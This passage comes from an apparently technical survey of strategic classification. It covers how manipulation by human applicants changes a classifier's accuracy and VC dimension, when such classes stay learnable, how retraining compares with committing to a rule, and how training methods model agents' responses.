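The simplest case in which flexibility doesn't help has one feature and three agents. A qualified agent is at 0, and unqualified agents are at −δ and δ, where δ ≤ α. A rule that accepts only 0 classifies all three original inputs correctly.

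Suppose a deterministic rule accepts the qualified agent after people have responded. Then it accepts some input z between −α and α. If z is zero or positive, z − δ lies between −δ and α − δ, so z is within α of δ and the agent at δ can reach it too. If z is negative, the same argument applies to the agent at −δ. Every deterministic rule that accepts the qualified agent therefore also accepts at least one of her neighbours.

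In a population made up of many such triples, any rule that accepts a qualified person also accepts at least one of her own unqualified neighbours. No rule is therefore more accurate than rejecting everyone, which is correct for two-thirds of the population. With d features, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld surround each qualified person with d + 1 unqualified ones, in a triangle for two features and a tetrahedron for three. The best possible accuracy is then the share of unqualified people, (d + 1)/(d + 2), even though a flexible classifier could label every original input correctly. This is 75% for two features and 80% for three.

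The best accuracy can also approach 50%. Put one person at every whole number, with the even numbers qualified and the odd ones unqualified. Any stretch of the line that an induced classifier accepts has a length of at least 2α. Since the labels alternate, qualified people outnumber unqualified ones in that stretch by at most one, so the number of correct decisions is at most half the people in it plus one half. The same goes for each rejected stretch. An accepted stretch and the rejected one after it therefore yield at most one correct decision more than half. Together they contain at least ⌊2α + 1⌋ people, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so

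accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋

The limit on accuracy is 70% for a reach of 2 and about 55% for a reach of 10. The learner can get close to these limits. With a reach of 2, she can do so by accepting only the inputs 0, 6, 12 and so on. Everyone from −2 to 2 can reach 0 and be accepted. Three of these people are qualified and two are not, while the unqualified person at 3 is rejected, so the rule classifies four of every six people correctly.

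### The effect on sample size

Learning a flexible class takes a lot of data because its VC dimension is high. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that the lost expressiveness sometimes reduces the amount needed. Let the reach be 0.4, and consider the points in the plane with whole-number coordinates. For every set of these points, the class contains a classifier that rejects a disc of radius 0.39 around each point in the set and accepts everything else. The class can label the points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. But everyone in a rejected disc is less than 0.4 away from an accepted input. Every classifier in the class therefore induces the same rule, "accept everyone". The induced class has VC dimension 0, which makes the class learnable, but only because it no longer matters which classifier the learner picks.

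Most classes of neural networks can't benefit like this. If such a class contains a classifier h(x), it also contains h(ax) for every positive a, because the learner can multiply the first-layer weights by a. If the class can label a set of points in every possible way, we can scale up the points and the classifiers together until every rejected point is farther than α from the nearest accepted input. Nobody then has a reason to move, so the induced class can also label the enlarged set in every way. Therefore, if the VC dimension of such a class is finite, manipulation can't lower it. For these networks, manipulation limits what the learner can express but doesn't reduce the amount of data that the standard bound requires.

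In other classes, manipulation can raise the VC dimension. Suppose the reach is 0.75 and each of four classifiers accepts a disc of radius 0.25, centred at (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) or just below and to the left of (0, 0). The discs don't overlap, so the VC dimension is 1. Manipulation expands each disc to radius 1. The four classifiers then label the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) in all four possible ways, so the VC dimension becomes 2. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conjectured that a learnable class always remains learnable under such distance costs, but Filmus and colleagues have since disproved this with an example covered in the next section.

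### Tests on random classifiers and random data

In their first experiment, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld measured how manipulation changes the complexity of a boundary. They drew random polynomial classifiers of degree 1 to 10 on a square with sides of 200, and varied the agents' reach from 2 to 40. For each setting, they computed the induced boundaries of 100 classifiers on a grid and looked for the lowest-degree polynomial that fitted each boundary well.

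With a small reach, the polynomial degree needed to fit the boundary hardly changed. With a larger reach, the induced boundary needed a higher degree than the published one, because collisions had created kinks. With the largest reaches, the degree still rose for simple classifiers but fell considerably for complex ones, because manipulation had removed much of the original boundary. The rise partly reflects the use of polynomial degree as the measure, since a polynomial needs many terms to follow even one sharp kink.

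In the second experiment, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld searched for the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve on a sample, instead of training a network. They drew 25 qualified and 25 unqualified people from two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions over two features, and varied the distance between the centres from 0 to 5. Agents had a reach of 0.5, 1 or 2. The researchers worked out which people each possible disc of radius α would let in, and looked for the combination of discs with the fewest mistakes.

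Without manipulation, some classifier always gets all 50 people right. With manipulation, the best accuracy dropped as the clouds moved closer together, and it dropped further when people had a larger reach. When the clouds overlapped heavily, it was still well above the best linear classifier's accuracy.

This comparison favours the flexible class because it uses the same 50 people to choose the classifier and to score it. When the centres coincide, the features contain no information about the labels, so no classifier can be expected to do better than chance on new people. Any advantage the flexible class has over the linear class on the sample is then overfitting. The experiment is better evidence of how much manipulation limits a flexible class than of how much a trained network would gain over a linear rule. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld suggest that these limits might reduce overfitting,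 since the learner can no longer fit a boundary tightly around individual training examples.

### When a larger class does harm

A flexible class may be less useful than it first appears, but it can't make things worse for a learner who commits first, provided she can find the best classifier in it. The strategic loss of a classifier depends on how people respond to that classifier, and the other classifiers she could have published make no difference. If a class H is part of a larger class H′, everything in H is still available, so

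lowest strategic loss in H′ ≤ lowest strategic loss in H

This inequality is about the whole population. With a limited sample, a learner with a larger class may still overfit.

Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, show that the inequality can fail when the learner doesn't commit. In their main model, the learner and the agents settle into a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice while the other side's stays fixed. Their theorem has three main conditions:

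- Both sides' losses are smooth and convex, and the game is "strongly monotone", which guarantees a single equilibrium.
- The equilibrium lies inside the learner's class and not on its edge, and agents would respond to a small change in the classifier.
- The equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, meaning that some other pair of choices would lower the learner's loss without raising the agents' loss.

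The theorem then guarantees that the learner can remove some classifiers from her class and reach a new equilibrium with a strictly lower loss.

In the proof, the learner starts at an equilibrium, where she can't gain from a small change to her classifier if the agents stay where they are. Once the agents' response is taken into account, however, a small step in the right direction lowers her loss. Normally she couldn't stay at the new classifier, because she would prefer a different one after the agents responded. If she removes every classifier she would prefer from her class, the new one is the best left and forms an equilibrium with the agents' response, without her having to commit to it.

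The theorem needs an extra condition if agents can change several things at once. Otherwise, a new classifier might lead them to change only things that don't affect the learner's loss, and then the learner gains nothing from a smaller class. Building the smaller class also requires knowing the agents' losses, which Handina and Mazumdar acknowledge the learner may not know. The theorem's conditions exclude neural networks, because their losses are not convex in their weights.

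Handina and Mazumdar's classification example doesn't need convexity. A share s of the population objects to the use of certain protected features. These people submit random data only if the learner's decisions depend on those features, and everyone else is always honest. Suppose there are two labels, s is 40%, and the best rule's error on honest data is 5% with the protected features and 10% without them. If the learner can use every feature, she will, and her error is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%. If her model class excludes the protected features, everyone is honest and her error is 10%.

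The first learner's class also contains the rule with a 10% error, so if she could commit to a rule, she would publish that one and do just as well. Without commitment, she would want to start using the protected features as soon as people were honest, so that rule isn't an equilibrium in her larger class. Unlike applicants who want to be accepted, the agents here are protesting, and the random data they submit includes random labels.

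### Retraining instead of committing

In practice, a learner may not work out people's responses in advance. She publishes a classifier, collects data from the people who respond to it, fits a new classifier to those data, and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. If h_t is the classifier in use, the next one is

h_{t+1} = the h in H that minimises E[ ℓ( y, h( x̂(h_t) ) ) ]

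If retraining converges, it ends at a stable classifier, one that is best on the data agents produce in response to it. Neither the learner nor the agents then have a reason to change, so the classifier and the agents' response form a Nash equilibrium. By contrast, a learner who commits to a classifier looks for the optimal one, which has the lowest loss after agents respond. She could always commit to the stable classifier and get the same loss as retraining, so retraining can't do better than the best commitment.

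Retraining can end up with a worse classifier. In the first section's threshold example, people at 0.6 or above are qualified and the optimal threshold is 0.70. Suppose the learner starts at 0.60, chooses among thresholds spaced 0.01 apart, and changes the threshold only if another one fits the latest data better.

| Threshold in use | Unqualified people who moved up to it | Qualified people who moved up to it | Best threshold on these data |
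|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | 0% | 0.61 |
| 0.62 | 8% | 2% | 0.63 |
| 0.64 | 6% | 4% | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | 5% | 5% | 0.65 |

At first, the people who move up to the threshold are mostly unqualified, so the learner keeps raising it to keep them out. When the threshold reaches 0.65, half of these people are qualified, and raising it further would no longer reduce the loss on the data. Retraining stops there, with an error of 5%. A threshold of 0.70 would make no mistakes if the learner published it, but its loss on these data is 10%.

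A learner whose class contained only thresholds of 0.70 and above would start at 0.70 and stay there, with no errors. As in Handina and Mazumdar's theorem, the learner who retrains does better with the smaller class, but the reason is slightly different because this game has several equilibria. A threshold of 0.70 is also stable in the larger class, but retraining from 0.60 stops before reaching it.

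Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining works well. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the classifier's parameters change by one unit. Suppose the loss is strongly convex in the parameters, with curvature at least γ, and its slope changes at a rate of at most β. If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges quickly to a single stable classifier. If the loss also changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, the parameters of every stable classifier lie within 2Lε/γ of the optimal ones, so retraining ends close to the optimum when agents respond weakly.

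Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the learner predicts less than 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and no prediction is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on data from 18,357 loan applicants, who could change three of their ten features. The logistic regression model converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly.

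Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining can converge to a result that is far from optimal. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, calculate the gap exactly for a learner who predicts a single number θ with squared loss. Raising θ by one unit raises the average outcome by μ and the standard deviation of outcomes by σ. The loss at the stable prediction, to which retraining converges, is 1 + σ²/(1 − μ)² times the lowest possible loss. If μ and σ are both 0.5, retraining ends with twice the lowest possible loss, because it ignores how the prediction affects the spread of the data. If only the average changes, the stable prediction is optimal.

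Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on a network's predictions instead of its weights, but it still uses retraining and aims for stability.

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* compares the two objectives by training networks against simulated responses on nine datasets. One method treats the responses as fixed at each step, as retraining does, while the other accounts for how they change with the network. The second method was more accurate on seven of the datasets, but on one of the others it reached only 64%, compared with 86% for the first. Since the best commitment is never worse than a stable classifier, the second method must have failed to find the best network on that dataset.

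### Who leads

So far, agents have always responded to the current classifier. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that this depends on who adapts faster. If a learner changes her classifier slowly, agents have time to adjust to each version, and she leads. If she retrains every few hours while agents adjust once a week, they do better to anticipate her reaction, so they lead and she follows. For example, ride-sharing drivers have coordinated to log off, which triggered higher prices, and then logged back on.

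Both sides can benefit when the agents lead. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, the learner predicts an outcome by linear regression, and agents can shift their features by up to B to raise the prediction. If the learner leads, the agents shift by the full B, and she reduces the weights on the features to limit the damage. If the agents lead, they shift by only 1, because they know that larger shifts would make her reduce the weights more.

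Suppose B is 2, the true weights have length 1, and each feature has a variance of 1. Manipulation then adds 0.4 to the learner's loss when she leads and 0.25 when the agents lead. The agents raise their average prediction by 0.4 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second.

In simulations with logistic regression, where only unqualified people could change their features, both sides again did better when the agents led, provided the reach was 2 and 10% or 50% of people were qualified. When 90% were qualified, or the reach was 1, who led made no difference in the long run.

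These results treat the agents as a single body that chooses one shift for everyone. Drivers can sometimes coordinate like that, but an individual loan applicant has no reason to hold back this year, because doing so can't influence next year's classifier.

Handina and Mazumdar use a similar regression game, in which the agents move first and the learner responds, to show that a larger model class can hurt the learner. With two features and linear regression, the agents shift by 1 and the learner's loss is 0.5. If the learner adds a bell-shaped function of the features to the model, the agents shift by about 3.4 and the loss rises to about 0.78.

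In both regression examples, however, the learner's model has no constant term. If it had one, she could subtract the effect of the shift from every prediction, just as a learner with a linear classifier can raise the threshold by α. Manipulation would then add nothing to her loss, whether she led or followed. A larger class of models can therefore raise or lower the loss of a learner who follows, depending on which models it adds.

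## A simple hypothesis class that manipulation makes unlearnable

In 2025, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conjectured that a learnable class stays learnable under manipulation when everyone has the same norm cost, meaning that the cost of a change is its size under some measure of length. Their four discs raise the VC dimension from 1 to 2, and similar examples with more features raise it roughly in proportion to the number of features. They looked for a class whose VC dimension goes from finite to infinite under manipulation and found none.

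In May 2026, Filmus and colleagues, including Rosenfeld, proved the conjecture false. Zhang and Conitzer, and separately Sundaram and colleagues, had already given examples of infinite VC dimension after manipulation, but those relied on specially designed graphs or on costs that differ from person to person. The new counterexample uses a single feature and gives everyone the same reach.

### Two people and four classifiers

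Let the feature be a score and the reach 1/3, and suppose the learner may choose from four classifiers:

| Scores the classifier accepts | Person at 1.333 | Person at 2.333 |
|---|---|---|
| none | stays out | stays out |
| 1.1 | gets in | stays out |
| 2.01 | stays out | gets in |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | gets in | gets in |

The person at 1.333 can move to any score from 1 to 1.667, and the person at 2.333 to any score from 2 to 2.667. The induced classifiers label these two people in all four possible ways, so the induced class has VC dimension 2.

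The original class has VC dimension 1 because no two of its classifiers accept the same score. To label two scores in all four ways, the class would need one classifier that accepts both and another that accepts only the first, so two classifiers would accept the first score.

The decimals encode whom a classifier lets in. A 1 in the first decimal place means that it lets in the person at 1.333, and a 1 in the second means that it lets in the person at 2.333. Every score a classifier accepts includes its code, so no two classifiers accept the same score. But the code shifts a score by less than 0.112, which is too little to change who can reach it. After manipulation, the differences that kept the VC dimension low therefore have no effect, and the classifiers differ only in whom they let in.

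### Any number of people and any reach

The same construction works for n people, at 1⅓, 2⅓ and so on up to n⅓. For each subset S of the numbers 1 to n there is one classifier. Its code x_S has a 1 in decimal place i for every i in S, and it accepts the scores

i + x_S for every i in S

There are 2^n classifiers, and their accepted sets are still disjoint, so the VC dimension is 1. After manipulation, each classifier accepts exactly the people in its subset S, so the VC dimension of the induced class is n.

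If S may be any finite set of positive whole numbers, this becomes a single class whose induced VC dimension is infinite, whatever the reach. Suppose the reach is 0.001 and people are at exactly 4, 5, 6 and so on. Codes for subsets of these people start at the fourth decimal place and shift a score by little more than 0.0001. The person at 5 can therefore reach the accepted score just above 5, if there is one, but no other accepted score. If the reach is 10, people at 20, 40, 60 and so on work in the same way. Filmus and colleagues prove the result with a different class. They build a separate block of classifiers for each n and each range of reaches from 2^−(m+1) to 2^−m, and lay the blocks side by side along the line. The counterexample also works with more features, since the points can lie on a line through the larger space.

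Because the class has infinite VC dimension, no sample is large enough to learn it for every population. For any sample size m, the population could be spread evenly over 2m of these positions, and the sample would then miss at least half of them. The class contains a perfect classifier for every pattern of labels, so the learner can't infer the missing labels from the ones she has seen. If a coin toss decides who is qualified at each position, any method will misclassify half of the unseen positions on average. Its expected error is therefore at least 25%, even though some classifier in the class makes no mistakes.

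### Infinitely many options

This is consistent with the d log k theorem of Cohen and colleagues for manipulation graphs. Someone who can move anywhere in an interval has infinitely many options, so k and the bound are both infinite. If we keep only the scores that some classifier accepts, the person at i⅓ has one option for each subset that contains i, or 2^(n−1) in total. The logarithm of that number is n − 1, so a VC dimension of n is about what the theorem allows. The construction works the same way as the example with references from eight companies, with decimals in place of company names.

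The counterexample needs infinitely precise features, so it doesn't apply to a bank that records incomes in whole pounds. If scores have six decimal places and the reach is 1/3, each person has 666,666 other scores to choose from. For any class of VC dimension 1, the counting argument for manipulation graphs then shows that the induced VC dimension is at most 23. That is a lot more than 1, but a few thousand examples would be enough for many purposes.

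A transitive graph does not guarantee learnability either. In another example by Filmus and colleagues, the line is divided into cells of length 1, and people can move anywhere within their own cell, which makes the graph transitive. A similar code still produces a class whose VC dimension rises from 1 to infinity under manipulation. Zhang and Conitzer's bound for transitive graphs does not help here, because taking one input from every cell gives an infinite set in which no input can present as another.

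### Publishing a classifier from outside the class

The code comes from research on adversarial examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, used it to study a learner whose opponent can move each input anywhere within reach to cause a mistake. Their classifiers do the reverse of those above, accepting everything except a few coded inputs. The class again has VC dimension 1. A qualified person counts as an error if the classifier rejects any input within her reach, so n qualified people can produce all 2^n patterns of errors.

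A learner who must publish a classifier from the class can fail badly. Suppose there are 3m positions, and the class contains only the classifiers that have a rejected input near exactly m of them. If the population consists of qualified people at the other 2m positions of one such classifier, that classifier makes no mistakes. A learner with m examples has seen at most half of the populated positions. She must choose a classifier with rejected inputs near m positions, and even if she avoids every position she has seen, at least half of the unseen positions are populated. On average, her classifier therefore fails on at least 25% of people.

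She could avoid this problem by accepting everyone, a rule outside the class. She could also take a majority vote among any three different classifiers from the class. Each rejected input belongs to only one classifier, so the other two always outvote it. Montasser and colleagues show that some such "improper" learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every form of reach. When some classifier in the class withstands every attack, their method works roughly as follows:

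1. Choose small groups of training examples, each about as large as the VC dimension, and for each group find a classifier in the class that withstands every attack on it.
2. Keep adding classifiers, giving more weight to the inputs that earlier ones got wrong, until at least five-ninths of them are right about every input within reach of a training example.
3. Publish the majority vote.

A small part of the sample determines the final vote, so good performance on the sample carries over to new people. The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, but it is always finite.

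For the class of Filmus and colleagues, publishing a classifier from outside the class does not help. A majority vote among three of their classifiers accepts nothing, because at most one of the three accepts any given score. No other choice helps either, because the argument with 2m positions applies to any published classifier. The classifier either accepts or rejects each unseen person, and a coin flip independent of the classifier has already determined whether that is a mistake.

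Adversarial attacks and attempts to gain acceptance differ in how much a label reveals about nearby inputs. Suppose some classifier in the class is perfect. Under attack, it must give every input within a person's reach that person's label. One training example therefore fixes the labels of a whole region, and the low VC dimension of the original class limits how the classifier can label the rest. When people want acceptance, an unqualified person's example is just as informative, because the perfect classifier must reject everything she can reach. A qualified person's example shows only that the classifier accepts some input within her reach, without showing which one.

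| Objective | Inputs a perfect classifier must accept for a qualified person | Does going outside the class always restore learnability? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic loss | at least one within her reach | no |
| Adversarial loss | all within her reach | yes |
| Loss of Lechner and Urner | her original input | yes |

All three objectives require the classifier to reject every input within an unqualified person's reach. Lechner and Urner treat their loss as a one-sided form of the adversarial loss, in which only unqualified people can move. This let them adapt the results of Montasser and colleagues.

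To handle the same uncertainty, the online algorithm of Cohen and colleagues keeps a collection of "experts", which are copies of an ordinary learning algorithm trained on different guesses. When it wrongly accepts an unqualified person, it trains the experts at fault to reject the input she presented. When it wrongly rejects a qualified person with k options, it replaces each expert that would have rejected all her inputs with up to k + 1 copies, each trained to accept a different one of those inputs. This works for finite k, but an interval of options would require infinitely many copies.

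### Classes that a formula can describe

The classifiers in the counterexample accept isolated points in an elaborate pattern, and nobody would use them to assess loan applications. Filmus and colleagues therefore look for a condition that rules out such patterns but still allows the classes people use.

Their condition is that formulas define both the class and the reach. A class is definable with k parameters if a single formula determines, for every input x and every list of k real numbers a, whether the classifier with parameters a accepts x. The formula may use constants, addition, multiplication, the exponential function, comparisons, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for some real number" and "for every real number". For linear classifiers with l features, the formula is

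a₁x₁ + … + a_l x_l ≥ a_{l+1}

so k is l + 1. The reach needs a formula of the same kind that determines whether an agent at x can move to x′. For straight-line distance, the sum of the squares of the changes must be at most α². Logarithms are also available, since z is the logarithm of t when exp(z) = t.

The theorem states that if the class and the reach are both definable, the induced class is learnable. The proof begins by writing out the induced classifier:

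ĥ_a accepts x exactly when, for some x′, x′ is within reach of x and h_a accepts x′

The right-hand side joins the two given formulas with "and" and puts the existential quantifier "for some x′" in front. The result is another formula of the permitted kind, so the induced class is definable too. It has the same k parameters, because each agent chooses x′ and the learner still controls only a.

It remains to show that definable classes have finite VC dimension. Take k = 1 and fix one agent. A theorem by the logician Alex Wilkie implies that the values of a for which she gets in form a finite collection of points and intervals, and that the number of pieces has a limit N that is the same for every agent. For m agents, the pieces have at most 2Nm endpoints, which divide the real line into at most 2Nm + 1 stretches. Nobody's outcome changes within a stretch, so each stretch and each endpoint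 gives one labeling, and the class can label m agents in at most 4Nm + 1 ways. If N is 3, seven agents have at most 85 of the 128 possible labelings, so the VC dimension is at most 6. With k parameters, a theorem of Johnson and Laskowski shows that the number of labelings grows at most like m^k. Since 2^m eventually exceeds that, the VC dimension is still finite.

In the counterexample, the code can serve as a single parameter. The first person gets in for one unbroken run of codes, the second for two separate runs, and the third for four. The number of runs keeps doubling with each person, so no N is large enough for everyone.

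The choice of permitted operations matters. Filmus and colleagues show that the theorem would fail if formulas could also use the fractional part of a number. Take one classifier for each whole number a, and let it accept, for every whole number y except 0, the score

y + the fractional part of √2·a·y

These accepted sets are also disjoint, so the VC dimension is 1. With a reach of 0.25, four of the classifiers already give two people every combination of outcomes:

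| a | Accepted score between 1 and 2 | Accepted score between 2 and 3 | Who gets in, of the people at 1.5 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 2.828 | only 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.828 | 2.657 | only 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.657 | 2.314 | both |
| 5 | 1.071 | 2.142 | neither |

Suitably chosen larger groups work the same way, so the induced VC dimension is infinite for any reach below 1/2. Even when one short formula with one parameter defines the class, the induced VC dimension can still be infinite if the formula can single out the whole numbers. Rounding within a bounded range doesn't cause this problem, because a formula can list the finitely many cases.

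### Which classes and costs the theorem covers

Many standard classes are definable. The last column gives the number of parameters for an example with ten features.

| Class | Parameters k | Example |
|---|---|---|
| linear classifiers | l + 1 | 11 |
| polynomial thresholds of degree q | C(l + q, q) | 66 for degree 2 |
| decision trees of depth t with degree-q tests | (2^t − 1) · C(l + q, q) | 77 for depth 3 and linear tests |
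| neural networks with a fixed architecture | number of weights and biases | 241 with one hidden layer of 20 units |

The networks may use rectified linear units, sigmoids or other common activation functions. Intersections of linear classifiers are covered too.

The theorem covers every l_p distance as a manipulation cost. These distances add up the changes to each feature after raising them to the power p, and they include straight-line distance (p = 2) and the plain sum of changes (p = 1). When an input is a list of shares that add up to 1, such as the split of a household's spending, the cost may also be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or the earth mover's distance. The KL divergence is a measure from information theory of how much two such lists differ, and the earth mover's distance is the least total cost of shifting shares from one category to another. An agent's reach can also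 vary with her input. In one example, the second feature measures her resources, and her reach equals that feature whenever it is positive.

The theorem also shows that neural networks with a fixed architecture remain learnable under any of these costs. But even the best such network may be inaccurate, because manipulation limits the decision boundaries a network can induce.

### How many examples

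If some classifier in the class is perfect after manipulation, strategic ERM needs a sample of the order of

( k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K ) / ε

where K is a constant that depends on the class and the reach. As ε shrinks, the term with k eventually dominates. But it grows slowly: with natural logarithms, log(1/ε) is 3 for a tolerance of 5% and about 7 for a tolerance of 0.1%. At realistic tolerances K could be much the largest term, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it, because Wilkie's proof shows that the limits exist without providing them.

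Filmus and colleagues obtain an explicit bound when both formulas use only polynomial equations and inequalities, with no exponentials or quantifiers. Let D measure the length of the description, counting both the number of polynomials and their degrees. The VC dimension of the induced class is then at most of the order of

k² · l · log D

and the same expression replaces K in the sample size.

The proof removes the quantifier, using a method that goes back to Alfred Tarski. For a threshold a on one score, the condition "for some x′, |x − x′| ≤ α and x′ ≥ a" simplifies to x ≥ a − α, which no longer mentions x′. In general, removing x′ makes the formula longer. Each agent's outcome then depends on the signs of up to D^O(kl) polynomials in the k parameters, where O(kl) stands for a constant times kl. A standard result limits the number of sign patterns these polynomials can produce to roughly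 the number of polynomials raised to the power k. Raising D^O(kl) to the power k gives D^O(k²l), and taking the logarithm gives the bound.

The bound can be far too high. For linear classifiers with ten features, the true VC dimension under straight-line distance is 11, with or without manipulation, but k²l is 1,210 even before we multiply it by log D and an unknown constant. For the small neural network in the table, k²l is about 580,000. The bound still guarantees learnability, but numbers this large are little help in deciding how much data to collect.

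But the counterexample shows that some dependence on log D is unavoidable. For a fixed n, a formula with one parameter can define the class by listing every accepted score, which takes about n·2^(n−1) equations. The logarithm of that number and the induced VC dimension are both roughly n. As n grows, the list gets longer without limit, and no single formula of the permitted kind covers the infinite class.

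When formulas include exponentials, an explicit bound is available only if all their quantifiers are "for some". The VC dimension is then at most log D times a factor that depends on the number of variables and exponentials. This case covers sigmoid networks, KL divergence and l_p distances for every p. The factor is computable, but Filmus and colleagues think it is probably not the best possible.

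### What the theorem leaves out

Definability is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. No formula with finitely many parameters defines the class of all classifiers, yet under a separable cost that class induces only thresholds and is easy to learn.

Filmus and colleagues list several cases their results don't cover, including a reach that repeats forever, such as the set of all x′ for which |sin(x′ − x)| is at most some small number. If formulas could use the sine function on all real numbers, they could again single out the whole numbers and the example with √2 would apply, so the exclusion is not just a weakness of the proof.

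Another case is a formula that needs "for every", such as one for a cautious learner who accepts an input only if a score is positive at every point within some distance of it. The induced class is still learnable, but the explicit bound applies only if she can rewrite the formula without "for every" and keep it reasonably short.

Costs that involve integrals can also fall outside the theorem. When the inputs are probability distributions, for example, the earth mover's distance involves a search over infinitely many ways to move the probability, and it may have no finite formula. Some of these costs simplify, such as the KL divergence between two bell curves with variance 1 and means μ and μ′, which equals the polynomial (μ − μ′)²/2. The total variation distance between the same curves requires a function that exponentials and arithmetic can't define, but an extension of the theorem covers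 it if the parameters stay within a bounded range.

The model also describes only which inputs agents can reach, not which one they choose. This is enough for the strategic loss when the value of acceptance is fixed, but not for a learner who retrains on the inputs people present. The bounds limit the number of examples needed, not the computing time.

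## Training algorithms, with known and unknown costs

The learner still needs a practical way to carry out strategic ERM. Standard training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the average loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. This is hard for strategic loss because each agent's response is itself the result of an optimisation and can jump when the weights change slightly.

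Suppose the learner sets a threshold on a score, and an unqualified agent has a score of 0.55 and can raise it by at most 0.1. At a threshold of 0.649, she raises her score and is accepted. At 0.651, she stays at 0.55 and is rejected. Between these jumps the loss is flat, so its slope is zero and can't guide changes to the threshold. Counting mistakes causes the same problem in ordinary training, where the usual remedy is a surrogate, a loss that changes gradually with the score. That isn't enough here, because the score she presents still drops from 0.65 to 0.55 as the threshold passes 0.65.

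A surrogate can also lose its convexity, the property that guarantees that following the slope leads to the global minimum. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) gives a condition under which two common surrogates, the hinge and logistic losses, stay convex. In its model only unqualified agents respond, and the condition is that the score they present is a convex function of the weights. This holds if agents value the score itself and the cost is squared distance, since every agent then raises her score by a fixed multiple of the squared length of the weight vector. It fails if agents care only about being accepted, because the score they present can then jump as the weights change, which a convex function can't do.

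### A softened agent

In 2021, Levanon and Rosenfeld removed the jump by replacing the agent with a softened one. She still maximises value minus cost, but the value of presenting a score z now rises smoothly from −1 to 1:

σ(z) = ½√( (z/τ + 1)² + 1 ) − ½√( (z/τ − 1)² + 1 )

The smaller τ is, the closer this curve comes to a sharp step from rejection to acceptance.

The first term of the formula is convex and the second is concave. A computer can reliably maximise a concave function because any local maximum is also a global maximum. The "convex-concave procedure" starts at the agent's original input, replaces the convex term with its tangent there, and maximises the resulting concave function. It then repeats these steps from the new point. It usually converges within five rounds, though possibly to a local maximum that is not global.

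For a linear classifier, training then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of original inputs and compute each softened agent's response to the current weights.
2. Compute the surrogate loss at these responses, using the true labels.
3. Work out how the loss changes with the weights. A weight affects the score of the input an agent presents, and it also affects which input she presents. Software that can differentiate the solution of an optimisation problem supplies the second effect.
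4. Adjust the weights and move on to the next batch.
5. Stop when accuracy on a separate validation set no longer improves.

Most runs needed at most seven passes through the data. The method also works for neural networks whose score is linear in whatever agents can change. For example, agents might change the values in the network's last hidden layer, which makes sense only if those values represent things people can alter.

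Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the method with simulated gaming on four datasets. Three were the Apontador spam data, records of which credit card customers defaulted, and a set of 984 card transactions, half of them fraudulent. On these three, with squared-distance costs at three levels of gaming, strategic ERM came close to the accuracy of a standard model when nobody games it. The fourth dataset followed 422 firms for up to 14 periods and recorded which went bankrupt. The classifier was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, and a firm could change only its latest figures. Strategic training beat standard training by roughly 15 percentage points.

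These recoveries are less surprising than they look, because raising a linear classifier's threshold can undo gaming completely, as the section on linear classifiers explained. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) prove this for a wide range of known distance costs in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*. The same argument covers any known cost that depends only on the change to the input, including the mixed cost in the spam test. Full recovery was therefore always possible in these linear tests, and the experiments mainly show that the optimisation works.

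They also measure accuracy against softened agents. Take a single score with weight 1 and the boundary at 0, and let the cost be squared distance. An agent would then pay up to 2 to get in, so her true reach is about 1.41. The table shows where two agents end up:

| Starting score | Exact best response | Softened, τ = 1 (training) | Softened, τ = 0.2 (testing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.26 |
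| −1 | 0 | −0.72 | −0.98 |

Both real agents are accepted. With the τ that Levanon and Rosenfeld used for training, neither softened agent is. With the τ they used for testing, the first overshoots and the second hardly moves, because the procedure stops at a local peak close to where she started. The length of the weight vector also affects how far softened agents move. Halving all the weights and the threshold leaves every real decision unchanged but flattens the curve, so they move less. In principle, a learner could suppress simulated gaming by shrinking the weights.

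Podimata's broader objection to smoothing is that people in the settings that motivate the field care about passing a threshold, and it is often impossible to find a smooth loss that takes their responses into account. Podimata also notes that the method has no theoretical guarantees.

### A hinge loss that keeps its margin

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, dispensed with simulated responses for linear classifiers. Their starting point was the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise. With a label y of 1 or −1, it is

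max( 0, 1 − y·(w·x − b) )

The training loss penalizes mistakes. It also penalizes correct decisions about people who fall too close to the decision boundary, and the resulting margin helps the classifier do well on people who weren't in the training data.

The obvious way to adapt the hinge loss is to evaluate it at the manipulated input, but this destroys the margin. Every agent who moves lands exactly on the boundary, where the loss is 1 whatever her label and however far she came. The alternative is the strategic hinge loss. It uses the original input and adds the most that an agent could gain by moving. For straight-line distance and a reach of α, this is

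max( 0, 1 − y·(w·x − b + α‖w‖) )

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The margin now runs from the induced boundary. With a reach of 2 and weights of length 1, the two versions compare as follows:

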